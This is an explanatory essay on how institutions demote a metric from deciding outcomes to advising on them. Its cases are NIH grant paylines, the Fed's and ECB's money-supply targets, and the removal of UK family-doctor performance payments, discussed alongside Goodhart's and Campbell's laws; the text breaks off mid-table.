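# How Institutions Demote a Dominant Metric to Advisory Status

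## What it means for a metric to decide or to advise

A metric is a number that represents the quality or performance of a person, organisation or system, such as a test score, a credit score or a hospital's average waiting time. Institutions usually adopt metrics to inform their decisions, but over time many metrics come to determine those decisions. For example, a funder may award money solely on whether an applicant's score is above a cutoff, regardless of what else is in the file. Demotion is a formal decision to reverse this. Officials may still consult the metric, but it no longer determines the outcome. Funding agencies, central banks, ministries and universities have all tried demotion, in quite different ways.

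The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, demoted its review scores to advisory status in January 2026. At least three scientists read each grant application and rate its likely impact from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The review panel generally discusses the better-rated half of the applications, every member votes, and the agency averages the votes into one score, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks the score against those of comparable applications, with lower percentiles being better. Before the change, about half of NIH's institutes set a "payline", a cutoff score or percentile.

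Suppose an institute had its payline at the 10th percentile and was considering two applications, one at the 9th percentile and one at the 11th. Under the old practice, it would almost certainly have funded the first and rejected the second. NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 round. The director now considers both percentiles alongside the written critiques, the institute's priorities and budget, and the applicants' career stages and existing funding, and may well choose the application at the 11th.

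One argument for the change is that a payline treats applications with the same score alike, even if reviewers disagreed more about one of them. At a webinar that NIH (2026) held in August, Jon Lorsch, its deputy director for outside research, pointed out that an application can end with a final score of 30 whether its three reviewers all gave it a 3 or began at 1, 3 and 6.

NIH's own accounts differ on how much the score used to decide. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, said in the webinar that at payline institutes one number determined whether an application got money. According to the 2025 announcement, institutes did not fund every application inside the line, and they funded some outside it in special cases. Karl Malik, of the institute for diabetes and kidney diseases, added that both stages of NIH review are advisory, so formally the score never settled a funding decision.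 In practice, according to Virginia Tech's *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines*, institutes posted their paylines publicly and funded nearly everything inside them. A metric can therefore be advisory under the rules but decisive in practice, and a reform that changes only the rules may not change how the metric is used.

### Terms and statuses

A *target* is a level of a metric that an organisation has been ordered to reach, such as the British government's 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April 2020. A *threshold* is a value at which a decision or a legal duty changes, such as the four-hour mark in English emergency departments, after which a patient's wait counts as a failure. The *stakes* are what someone gains or loses depending on a metric's value: money, a job, a sanction or reputation. An *advisory metric* is one that decision-makers may consult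 but that does not settle the decision by itself.

There are several stages between a metric that settles everything and one that nobody collects. The table lists them from strongest to weakest, using a university entrance test as the example.

| Status | Effect on the decision | The entrance test |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | The value alone fixes the outcome | Everyone with 70 or more gets in |
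| Weighted part of a formula | The number counts for a fixed share of a total, and the total fixes the outcome | Test 60%, interview 40%; the highest totals get in |
| Rebuttable presumption | Crossing a threshold settles the matter unless the affected party shows otherwise | A score under 70 means rejection unless the applicant makes a case |
| One input to judgement | Decision-makers see the number and weigh it as they think fit | Tutors read the score with the rest of the file |
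| Published statistic | No procedure refers to the number, but anyone can look it up | The university prints average scores each year |
| No longer collected | None | The university drops the test |

An institution demotes a metric when it stops using it as an automatic rule, a formula or a presumption and instead treats it as one input or a published statistic. Cutting a metric's weight from 60% to 40%, or lowering a threshold, is a weaker step because the metric still determines the outcome, though less strictly.

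Demoting a metric is different from abolishing it. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 in its automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae (2025) removed that minimum for loan files created from 16 November 2025. Lenders must still request a score for every borrower, as National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reported. If the score had been abolished too, no lender could have consulted it, and nobody could later have checked whether lending still followed it.

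An institution can also keep a number and hide it. In August 2026 NIH opened a consultation on how it reports review outcomes. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post on a biomedical researcher's blog, describes the proposals as hiding scores and percentiles so that staff have to take a fuller view of the science. *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (SEJ, 2026), from a news digest, reported worries about transparency and political interference. Such worries apply to demotion in general, because a public cutoff constrains officials as well as applicants, and whoever removes it gains discretion.

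### Where a number gets its force

A metric decides most plainly when payment depends on it. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes a teaching experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, where contractors were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose and ended up teaching the answers to items on the final test. A metric can also decide through a gate or a sanction, without a bonus. For example, a borrower with a credit score of 619 fell one point short of Fannie Mae's minimum. Payment and sanctions are often combined. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (Van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes American schools where pupils' scores determined the school's budget, the teachers' salaries and whether the principal kept the job, and where teachers helped pupils to cheat.

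A published metric can affect outcomes even when no rule requires anyone to act on it. Van Thiel and Leeuw relay the observation that a college ranked too high because of a measurement error will start to attract better students and may in time earn the rank. Students use the ranking to choose a college, so no official has to act on it.

The habits of the people who judge are harder to see than the other three sources, and they can outlast them. Someone who has sorted files by score for years knows what a fundable score looks like, and departing from it takes more effort than following it. Nora Volkow directs NIH's institute on drug abuse, which funded applications out of score order long before the new policy. She told the NIH webinar that staff there must justify proposing an application that scored poorly, and that this makes much more work for them. When an exception needs a written case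 and the ranking doesn't, busy people will tend to follow the ranking, whatever the policy is called. A reform can therefore remove the bonus or the gate and leave most of a number's influence in place.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The usual argument for demotion rests on two short statements from the 1970s. One is Goodhart's law, which originally read "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, offered it as a "jocular footnote" at a 1975 conference in Australia, after several countries' money-supply measures had stopped behaving as forecast (Goodhart, 1997, *Whither Now?*). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's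 1997 restatement.

Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, set it out in a paper on how to tell whether social programmes work. A version of the paper was presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974.

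Goodhart's law concerns the breakdown of a statistical relationship, while Campbell adds that the work itself gets worse. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where officers were under pressure to raise it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. The sociologist who studied the practice believed that many of the confessions were false. The practice distorted both the clearance rate and the sentencing of burglars.

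Campbell called the evidence for his law predominantly anecdotal, and Goodhart, in the reference entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes his as a throwaway line based on limited observation. Metrics also become less useful for reasons that involve no cheating. Van Thiel and Leeuw list four processes, drawn from earlier work by Meyer and Gupta. People may get so good at the work that nearly everyone scores well. They may learn to raise the number without improving the work. Weak performers may leave, so that those who remain look alike, or real differences in performance may be ignored. Only the second process fits Campbell's fear, but any of the four can make a metric useless for distinguishing good work from bad.

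That is a reason to stop letting the number decide, but it doesn't show that the work will improve afterwards. The pressure that tempts some people to cheat also gets others to try harder, and demoting the metric may remove both effects. *Using targets to improve public services*, by the British think tank the Institute for Government, finds that the government met its target of 100,000 daily tests only by encouraging tests of low-priority cases and reclassifying what counted as a test. It also finds that well-planned targets can improve services and that scrapping them is not always right. Officials who lose one number may also switch to another available number, a move known as *substitution*, and the new number then comes under the same pressure.

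The laws give some reason to expect that a demoted metric will become more accurate. Campbell trusted Chicago's census figures more than its voting figures, because jobs and power had long depended on the votes and hardly anything had depended on the census. He also thought that achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers teach normally rather than to the test. More accurate test scores are worth having, but they don't necessarily mean that children are better taught.

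### Three candidates and a cutoff

To see the difference between deciding and advising, suppose three candidates compete for two places. Each has a test score and a rating from an expert who has read their work, both out of 100.

| Candidate | Test | Expert rating | Weighted sum (60% test, 40% rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 82 | 60 | 73.2 |
| Ben | 71 | 75 | 72.6 |
| Chloe | 69 | 90 | 77.4 |

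With a cutoff of 70 on the test, Ana and Ben get the places. Chloe misses the cutoff by one point, and her rating, the highest of the three, cannot make up for it. Under the weighted sum, Chloe and Ana get the places. Ben's two-point lead over Chloe on the test adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points to his total, but her higher rating adds five times as much to hers. A panel that reads the files and cares most about the work itself might choose Chloe and Ben. Because the panel uses judgement, it might also choose another pair, and applicants find its decisions harder to predict.

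Now suppose the institution drops the cutoff and tells its panel to use judgement. Three candidates are too few to show whether the panel does so, but with a few thousand, we can check by grouping them by test score and calculating the share of each group that gets a place.

| Test score | 66–67 | 68–69 | 70–71 | 72–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the old cutoff | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| After a real demotion | 41% | 45% | 49% | 53% |
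| After a demotion on paper only | 6% | 9% | 84% | 88% |

People who score 69 and people who score 70 are, on average, very similar, including in their expert ratings, so a panel that weighed everything would select them at almost the same rate. If the chance of selection still jumps from 9% to 84% at the old cutoff, the panel is still using the cutoff.

The check can mislead in both directions. A panel may ignore the cutoff of 70 and rank everyone by test score until the places run out. The jump then appears at the score where they run out, and an analyst who looks only at 70 will miss it. Alternatively, candidates just under 70 may have retaken the test or been marked leniently, so those at 70 differ from those at 69 in ways that could themselves produce a jump.

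Statisticians also use strict cutoffs to learn what selection does for people. In a regression discontinuity design, they compare how people on either side of the line fare later. Campbell recommended the design but noted that administrators resist it because they like to make exceptions, even to their own rules. Volkow described a looser comparison at the drug abuse institute, which once used stimulus money to fund applications that had just missed the cutoff. Staff later found no difference between those projects and the ones that had made it. This supports the idea that a few points near the cutoff carry little information. Volkow concluded more broadly that scores do not predict success, but comparing projects with similar scores cannot establish that.

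### Four questions for every case

Four questions separate a demotion that worked from one that was only announced:

1. Did the formal rule change?
2. Did decisions stop following the number?
3. Did the change survive a new leadership?
4. What happened to the underlying purpose, the work that the number was meant to measure?

NIH has clearly changed its formal rule, but there is little evidence on whether its decisions changed. The blogger DrugMonkey sat on a panel that scored applications for the 2026 budget year and later found that few had been funded, although many had seemed to score in single-digit percentiles. DrugMonkey suspects that staff had already moved away from the ranking. Tighter funding could also explain the result, since strong applications fail under any rule when there are fewer awards. By DrugMonkey's figures, the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13%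 in the 2025 budget year, before the payline policy took effect, largely because of a switch to multi-year funding. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows the number of awards falling in 2025 and again in 2026. It is too early to know whether a later NIH director will bring paylines back, which would be a *reinstatement*, or whether the research will be any better.

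The question about purpose is the hardest in every case, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the change. Two kinds of study can provide this. A *natural experiment* compares places where a policy changed with similar places where it did not, so that influences common to both cancel out. Campbell's example is a study of American state laws on reclaiming welfare payments from the estates of the dead, which compared about 40 adoptions and about 40 repeals with nearby states that had left their laws alone. An *interrupted time series* tracks one measure for a long period before and after a change, and tests whether the measure shifts at that date by more than its usual trend and seasonal swings would explain. It works best when the change is abrupt, as with Britain's 1967 crackdown on drink-driving, and usually misses gradual changes.

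NIH could serve as a natural experiment, since about half of its institutes never used paylines and the shortage of awards affected the whole agency. A time series for the payline institutes alone could not separate the effects of the new policy from those of the shortage. Campbell also gave two warnings about time series that matter for demotions. New administrations tend to change how they keep records when they change policy, which can make the figures before and after impossible to compare. And a reform that follows an unusually bad year will often look like a success, because the next year tends to be closer to normal anyway.

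## How central banks demoted money-supply targets

A money-supply target is a growth rate, or range of rates, that a central bank sets for the amount of money in the economy. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and Germany's Bundesbank both began announcing such targets in the 1970s. Their ultimate aim was low inflation, but interest-rate changes take a long time to affect prices. The amount of money responds sooner, so a central bank could monitor money growth, adjust policy when growth strayed from the target, and expect inflation to follow. Economists call this kind of target an intermediate target.

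According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Aggregates* (2009), a central bank must be able to control an intermediate target, and the target must have a stable, predictable relationship with spending. M1, the US measure of cash and checking accounts, once met both conditions. *Is It Time to Look at M2 Again?* (Ragan and Trehan, 1998) traces this to two legal restrictions: banks could not pay interest on checking accounts, and customers could not write checks on any other account. People therefore kept roughly what they meant to spend in M1 and put their savings elsewhere. Because banks could not raise deposit rates to match the market, holding M1 became more costly as soon as the Fed pushed interest rates up.

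### How the European Central Bank arrived at 4.5%

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, published the reasoning behind its own figure in December 1998. The calculation rests on an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the stock of money, V is its velocity (how often the average euro changes hands in a year), P is the price level and Y is the real output of goods and services. If an economy has €100 billion of money and people spend each euro three times a year on average, they spend €300 billion a year, which must equal the value of what they bought.

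When two quantities each change by a few per cent, their product changes by about the sum of the two percentages. With small letters for growth rates, the identity becomes m + v ≈ p + y, or

m ≈ p + y − v

The money supply can grow as fast as prices and output combined, and faster still if velocity is falling, because people then hold more money for each euro they spend.

The ECB's *The quantitative reference value for monetary growth* (1998) defined price stability as inflation below 2%, and assumed that real output would grow by 2% to 2.5% a year and that velocity would fall by 0.5% to 1% a year. The table works through three combinations. The 1.5% inflation rate in the last row is an illustration, not an ECB assumption.

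| Combination | Inflation (p) | Real growth (y) | Velocity (v) | Money growth (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, with inflation at 2% | 2% | 2% | −0.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest, with inflation at 2% | 2% | 2.5% | −1% | 5.5% |
| Midpoints, with inflation at 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.25% | −0.75% | 4.5% |

The ECB chose 4.5% for M3, a broad measure of money that covers cash, most deposits of up to two years and money market funds. It said it chose a low figure because it wanted inflation below 2%, rather than at 2%, and expected velocity to fall by less than the full 1%.

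The ECB chose a single reference value for money growth rather than a range, because the public might think that interest rates would change automatically once growth left the range. Growth above the reference value would "under normal circumstances" signal a risk to prices, but it would not trigger an automatic response. Formally, the reference value was one input to judgement from the start, though an unusually prominent one.

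### The Federal Reserve, from M1 to no target

The Fed's targets had more legal weight. In *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2006) recounts that the Fed began reporting annual growth ranges in 1975, after a congressional resolution, and that Congress wrote the practice into law in 1977. The ranges constrained policy very little, because the Fed often missed them. It came closest to basing policy on money growth between October 1979 and 1982, when it managed the reserves that banks held without borrowing from it, to control M1 and M2 growth. Inflation fell from double digits, and the Fed abandoned the procedure. Bernanke judged that money had not been central to American policy since.

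M1 was already failing as a guide. In the mid-1970s people began to hold less of it than economists' models predicted. In the early 1980s banks introduced chequing accounts that paid interest, and small changes in interest rates could then move savings into or out of M1. The Fed set a range of 3% to 8% for M1 growth in 1986. When growth ran well above that range, officials concluded that savers were rearranging their money and that higher inflation was not coming. In February 1987 they kept ranges of 5.5% to 8.5% for M2 and M3 but set none for M1, as the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Objectives for 1987* (1987) explained.

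M2 was a logical substitute for M1 because it also included savings deposits, small time deposits and retail money market funds. A saver who moved $1,000 from a checking account to a savings account lowered M1 but left M2 unchanged.

Bond traders seem to have stopped paying much attention to M1 before the Fed formally gave it up. In February 1985 bond prices, already down that day, fell further after a weekly report put M1 above the Fed's range, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Still Above Fed's Target Range : Money Supply Falls $1.9 Billion*. In April 1986 M1 fell by more than many analysts had predicted, but bond prices hardly moved. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that since the Fed had stopped emphasising M1, "the market has learned not to emphasize it either". These are single days, and other news could have affected prices, but they suggest that practice changed before the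 formal rule did.

M2 lasted about six years as the Fed's main money-supply target. In the early 1990s it grew much more slowly than the models predicted. Many savings institutions were closing, banks were lending less and had little reason to compete for deposits, and households were moving money into bond and stock funds, which M2 leaves out. Ragan and Trehan report that the non-cash part of M2 fell from almost 27% of consumers' financial assets in 1989 to 17% in 1995. Prices kept rising in 1991 and 1992, but the Fed's P-star model, which used M2 to predict long-run inflation, would have forecast falling prices for those years if staff had not adjusted it by hand.

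On 20 July 1993, Fed chairman Greenspan told a House subcommittee that M2 "has been downgraded as a reliable indicator of financial conditions", at least for the time being, and that "no single variable has yet been identified to take its place" (Greenspan 1993). The Fed would examine many kinds of data, with real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) as one important guide. Officials would have to compare the real rate with the rate that would keep the economy at its productive potential, which nobody can observe. A measure that depends on so much estimation is poorly suited to a mechanical rule, which may be part of why the Fed did not repeat its substitution of 1987. Greenspan admitted that when the Fed watches many indicators, some will always point against a step that later turns out to have been necessary.

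The law still required ranges, so the Fed went on setting them even though they no longer influenced policy. At the same hearing, Greenspan announced a lower M2 range, 1% to 5%, and called the cut purely technical. The Fed was now fitting the target to the growth it expected. The legal requirement expired seven years later, and the Fed's policy committee set no ranges at its June 2000 meeting. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2000) said in a footnote that the ranges had not been useful for many years.

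The Fed also had an opportunity to reinstate M2 in early 1998, when the measure's relationship with interest rates seemed to be stabilizing. On the traditional reading, M2's rapid growth pointed to a strong economy. Ragan and Trehan, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, advised against relying on it because mutual funds would remain available, and savers could again move money into or out of them for reasons unrelated to spending. For instance, if worried investors sold shares and put the money in the bank, M2 would rise just as the economy was weakening.

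### The ECB moves money to second place

The ECB demoted monetary analysis largely by reordering the statement in which its president explains each interest-rate decision. The 1998 strategy had put money first. On 8 May 2003 the ECB (2003) announced that the statement would begin with economic analysis, which covers shocks to the economy and forecasts of growth and inflation. Monetary analysis would follow and serve mainly to cross-check the economic analysis against longer-term trends. The ECB kept the 4.5% reference value but stopped reviewing it every year. Trichet (2003), in *The ECB's monetary policy strategy after the evaluation and clarification*, said the yearly review had led some people to mistake the value for a target for the year ahead.

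The ECB officially called this a clarification, but *A case for money in the ECB monetary policy strategy*, a paper critical of the decision, called it a "de facto downgrading". Later research on the ECB's behaviour supports that description. In the lecture *Money and inflation*, Schnabel (2023), a member of the ECB's executive board, cites evidence that money growth stopped being a significant driver of the bank's policy.

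In its next strategy review, the ECB (2021) adopted a plain 2% inflation target and dropped the separate monetary pillar. It now pairs its economic analysis with a "monetary and financial analysis", much of which examines how interest rates reach firms and households through banks and markets. Schnabel said a distinct pillar for money was no longer essential.

### Why the demotion lasted

Neither bank has gone back to steering by money. One likely reason is that the committee that demoted the money-supply target also set interest rates. Once the Fed's committee stopped acting on M1, nobody further down could go on applying it, whereas NIH has to change the way many institute directors and their staff treat a score. But the same committee could have restored the target at any meeting, so its control better explains why the change took hold quickly than why it lasted.

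That control has a drawback for outsiders. The Congressional Research Service complained that without a clear indicator, the Fed's overseers must rely heavily on the Fed's own account of its policy. FXStreet's *ECB gives itself a pat on the back* (2025) made a similar complaint about the ECB's 2025 assessment of its strategy, which it said contained too little self-criticism given the inflation of the preceding years.

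Central banks can also observe their final goal, because inflation figures come out every month. The Fed could therefore see that M2 implied falling prices while prices rose. A research funder has no monthly figure for the value of its research. But visibility alone cannot explain the change, since inflation was just as visible in 1975, when the Fed adopted its ranges. Schnabel adds that economists later built models that explained the economy's ups and downs without a role for money. Officials who gave up the money target therefore had another framework to use.

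The breakdown of the old relationship is a strong explanation for the United States but a weak one for the euro area, where the ECB still defended the long-run usefulness of M3 after demoting it. Six months after the decision, Trichet saw little reason to think that the long-run demand for money had become unstable. Falling share prices had driven investors into safe assets and inflated M3, but he treated this as a temporary distortion.

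Bernanke attributed the American breakdown more to deregulation and new financial products than to Goodhart's law, under which the targeting itself would have been the cause. He doubted that the law applied much to the Fed, which had never systematically exploited the link between money and inflation, except perhaps from 1979 to 1982. The cause matters because demoting the target might have repaired M2 if targeting had spoiled it, but could not undo the effect of mutual funds.

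Continued publication of money data probably did the least to make the demotion last. Both banks kept collecting the data, which let critics check what it would have predicted but also made it easier to reinstate the targets. By the time Bernanke spoke in 2006, the Fed had stopped publishing M3 but still published M1 and M2, and none of the three became a target again.

### Did the banks lose a useful warning?

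The critics of 2003 wanted the ECB to use M3 differently, not to return to the old arrangement. *A case for money in the ECB monetary policy strategy* argued that the reference value could mislead and proposed using the "real money gap", the difference between the price-adjusted stock of money and its normal long-run level. Unlike a one-year growth rate, the gap includes any excess money left over from earlier years. The paper maintained that there seemed to be no better indicator of euro-area inflation.

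For most of the next two decades, inflation was too low to test that claim rigorously. In the two and a half years after the pandemic began, M1 in the euro area grew by more than 30%, and inflation rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. *Does money growth help explain the recent inflation surge?* (2023), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, found that money growth and inflation move one for one when inflation is high and have almost no connection when it is low. It also found that forecasts after the pandemic would have been better if forecasters had paid attention to money.

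*Money growth and the post-pandemic inflation surge*, by Borio, Hofmann and Zakrajšek, later updated the work. It compared "excess" money growth in 2020 (growth in broad money minus growth in real output) with average inflation in 2021 and 2022 across 31 economies. The link was close to one for one in the full sample, but much of that was due to Argentina and Turkey, where inflation was very high. Without them, an extra 10 percentage points of excess money growth went with about 3.4 points more inflation, and with forecasts that underestimated inflation by about 1.5 points more. The link with inflation remained after accounting for the strength of each recovery and the size of government deficits.

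The relationship was no longer statistically significant when the economists compared money growth in 2021 with inflation in 2022 and 2023, again excluding Argentina and Turkey. Money growth also did not help explain the forecasters' errors. A central bank that had returned to relying mainly on money growth because of the first result would have had a much poorer guide almost immediately. The economists concluded that using money growth well still takes judgement.

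The successful prediction does not establish what caused the inflation. Schnabel pointed out that the ECB also bought bonds on a large scale between 2015 and 2018, yet money growth was only moderate and inflation stayed subdued. During the pandemic, by contrast, governments made large transfers to households, and firms borrowed heavily, often with state guarantees. On this view, money growth was a sign that demand would hold up and let firms pass on their higher costs. This signal would still have been useful in 2020, and Schnabel called money growth an "underappreciated harbinger" of the risk.

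The BIS findings also suggest that the demotion lasted partly because money growth carried little information while inflation was low, so central banks lost little by ignoring it and had little reason to bring it back. The danger is that officials will be out of the habit of consulting an advisory number by the time they need it. Signorini (2024), then director general of the Bank of Italy, said that the idea of a policy-relevant link between money and prices had been "gradually forgotten".

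Giving the money supply its old prominence again would also have caused false alarms. In July 2023, M1 in the euro area was more than 9% lower than a year earlier, its first annual fall since records began in the 1970s. Declines in inflation-adjusted M1 had preceded every previous euro-area recession. Schnabel argued that this decline gave little indication of how far the economy would slow, because savers were mostly moving money from overnight deposits into accounts that had begun to pay more interest.

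## Removing payment from family doctors' scores and university publication points

An institution can also demote a metric by ending the payments that depend on it. It may still collect and publish the number, but nobody earns more by raising it. Unlike a central bank, a health service that does this must wait to see how thousands of separate medical practices respond. The best evidence comes from Britain, where Scotland ended its performance payments to family doctors in 2016 and England kept them. More recently, Norway and Denmark stopped paying universities for their publications, though only Norway kept collecting the data.

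### How the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid doctors

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) began in all four UK countries in April 2004. British family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), typically work in small, doctor-owned practices that contract with the National Health Service (NHS). The original scheme had more than 150 indicators. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of practice income at 20–25%.

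A clinical indicator was usually the percentage of a practice's patients with some condition, such as diabetes, who had received a particular test or treatment, or whose last reading met a target. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma explain in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* that payment rose in a straight line between a lower and an upper threshold. If an indicator was worth up to £1,000 and had thresholds at 40% and 90%, a practice would get nothing for scoring 40%, £500 for 65%, and the full £1,000 for 90%. Treating the remaining 10% of patients would earn nothing more. Practices could also leave patients out of the calculation for reasons such as a bad reaction to a drug or a refusal of treatment, which the scheme called exception reporting.

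*Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first two years an average practice could earn up to £382 for testing the blood of patients on lithium, a psychiatric drug, and up to £636 for keeping their lithium levels within the safe range. Across more than 100 indicators, the scheme cost over £1 billion a year and raised the average income of non-salaried GPs by £23,000, or about 30%.

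The government had offered the money in return for better care, and both sides thought GPs needed higher incomes because the profession was struggling to recruit. According to Ho and colleagues, ministers came to believe that they were paying for quality that had stopped improving, while GPs saw their incomes fall behind inflation.

Officials reviewed the indicators every year. They dropped three clinical indicators in 2006, and eight more in 2011 because nearly every practice already scored highly on them. The biggest cut came in 2014, when officials removed 40 of the 121 indicators, according to the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies GP records to researchers. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) write that officials made such removals because they thought performance was high and stable,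 or that other kinds of care mattered more. There was also a wider worry that practices were spending money on documenting care without improving it, and neglecting whatever the scheme did not pay for.

### Some scores held up after payment ended

When the 2014 cut took effect, the evidence on removing payments was fairly reassuring. Guthrie and Morales (2014), in *What happens when pay for performance stops?*, found "no evidence of serious harm so far", though they wanted researchers to evaluate any later changes. Kontopantelis and colleagues had just published a study of records from 644 practices, covering eight indicators that had lost their payments in 2006 or 2011.

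Six of the eight had paid practices for measuring blood pressure, cholesterol or blood glucose in patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. In the year after payment ended, five of the six stayed close to their earlier trends. Cholesterol testing in patients with heart disease was 1.2 percentage points below its trend.

However, the QOF still paid practices for controlling blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose in the same patients, and it counted patients with no reading as having missed the target, so a practice that stopped measuring would have lost that payment. Kontopantelis and colleagues warned that their results might not apply where payment ended completely.

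Linked payments do not explain all the findings. The payment for vaccinating people with asthma against flu ended in 2006, and about two-thirds of these patients did not qualify the practice for payment through another illness or their age. After adjustment for changes in the sample, the vaccination rate in 2011–12 was only 0.7 percentage points lower than in the last paid year. Practices vaccinate many groups every autumn anyway, so continuing to vaccinate asthma patients may have taken little extra effort.

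The 2014 cut also removed some of the linked payments. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of the dropped indicators and six surviving ones in 2,819 English practices. All 12 fell in the first year, while the six hardly changed. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 points. In 2011, when practices lost payment only for *testing* heart patients' cholesterol, the shortfall in testing had been 1.2 points. The two cholesterol figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the remaining payment had done much to keep practices testing after 2011.

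Kontopantelis and colleagues had suggested that the NHS could retire indicators once scores were high and spend the money on new ones, while keeping most of the earlier gains. The results from 2014 make that look too optimistic for indicators with no linked payment.

England later restored some of the dropped payments, which let researchers test the effect of bringing them back. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) examined yearly checks for people with serious mental illness. Payment for recording body mass index (BMI) ended in April 2014, while payment for measuring blood pressure continued, so blood pressure checks served as the comparison. The share of patients with a BMI check fell from 66% to 50% in a year and then stayed at about 48%. When payment returned in 2019, the share rose to 57%. After adjusting for changes in blood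 pressure checks, the researchers estimated an eventual fall of 14.3 percentage points and a recovery of 10.2.

### Scotland ends all the payments

In April 2016 Scotland abolished the QOF to reduce paperwork for GPs and give them more time with patients. Pulse reported in *Quality of care ‘decreased’ after QOF abolished in Scotland, study suggests* that the money went into practices' basic funding to support a move towards local clusters of practices. The money therefore no longer depended on scores. Scotland continued to collect data for a subset of the indicators for three more years.

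Scotland's removal of payments made a much better natural experiment than the English removals. English officials had chosen which indicators to drop, often because scores were already high, so the dropped indicators may have been unusual. Scotland stopped paying for all of its indicators, including those for care it still considered important, while England kept paying for much of the same care.

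Morales and colleagues compared 16 indicators in the two countries, using an interrupted time series with England as the comparison. The yearly figures covered 2013–14 to 2018–19, three years on each side of the change, and came from practices with about 5.6 million patients in Scotland and 56 million in England. Twelve of the 16 indicators were significantly lower in Scotland after one year, and ten were after three years. The table shows a selection.

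| Indicator | Scotland, 2013–14 | Scotland, 2018–19 | Estimated effect at three years, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan recorded, serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 (−45.5 to −35.0) |
| Foot screening recorded, diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 (−33.9 to −11.7) |
| Blood pressure controlled, stroke | 85.0% | 71.2% | −16.6 (−20.6 to −12.7) |
| Blood pressure controlled, hypertension | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 (−19.4 to −7.9) |
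| Blood glucose below the most lenient limit, diabetes | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 (−8.4 to −1.5) |
| Flu vaccination, coronary heart disease | 82.1% | 74.6% | −3.2 (−7.6 to 1.2) |
| Aspirin or similar drug, coronary heart disease | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 (−3.3 to 0.6) |

The flu vaccination rate among Scottish heart patients fell by 7.5 percentage points over the period, but it had already been falling by about 1.2 points a year while practices were still paid for it. The estimated effect of ending payment is less than half of the total fall and is not statistically significant.

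Three yearly figures are weak evidence of a trend. The 16 indicators made up only about 30% of Scotland's clinical indicators, and many of them covered heart and circulatory disease. Local changes in some areas might also have affected scores, but they would have had to be very large to produce a fall of 40 points, and no other national programme targeted these indicators.

### Why the loss can exceed the gain

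Ho and colleagues combined the Scottish results with other studies of the QOF, some from when payments began and some from when they ended. One year after payment began, the median indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. One year after payment ended, the median indicator was 10.7 points below trend, and after three years it was 12.8 points below. At first sight, paying for a score and then stopping seems to leave patients worse off than never paying.

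Much of the gap between the estimated gain and the estimated loss comes from the trends the researchers used for comparison. Scores were generally rising before 2004, because of new clinical guidelines and other efforts to improve care, but were mostly flat by the time payments ended. Suppose 70% of patients get a certain check and the rate is rising by 4 points a year when payment begins. Three years later the rate is 83%. The old trend would have taken it to 82%, so the estimated gain is 1 point. The rate then settles at 85%, and three years after payment ends it is 72%. Because the recent trend was flat, the estimated loss is 13 points, even though more patients get the check than before the scheme began.

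The estimated gain of 1 point assumes that the rate would have kept rising by 4 points a year without payment. For 11 indicators, the old trend predicted impossible scores above 100% by the third year, and Ho and colleagues left out those estimates. If other indicators would also have levelled off, the true gain from payment was larger than 0.7 points.

The two sets of indicators also differ. For example, few practices routinely recorded pregnancy advice for women with epilepsy before the QOF paid them to, so there is no earlier figure for calculating a gain, but the collapse after payment ended counts as a loss. Ho and colleagues could estimate both effects for 14 groups of matching indicators. At three years, the median gain was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9, so matching the indicators removes most of the gap.

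Their results by type of indicator help to explain the rest:

| Type of indicator | Example | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
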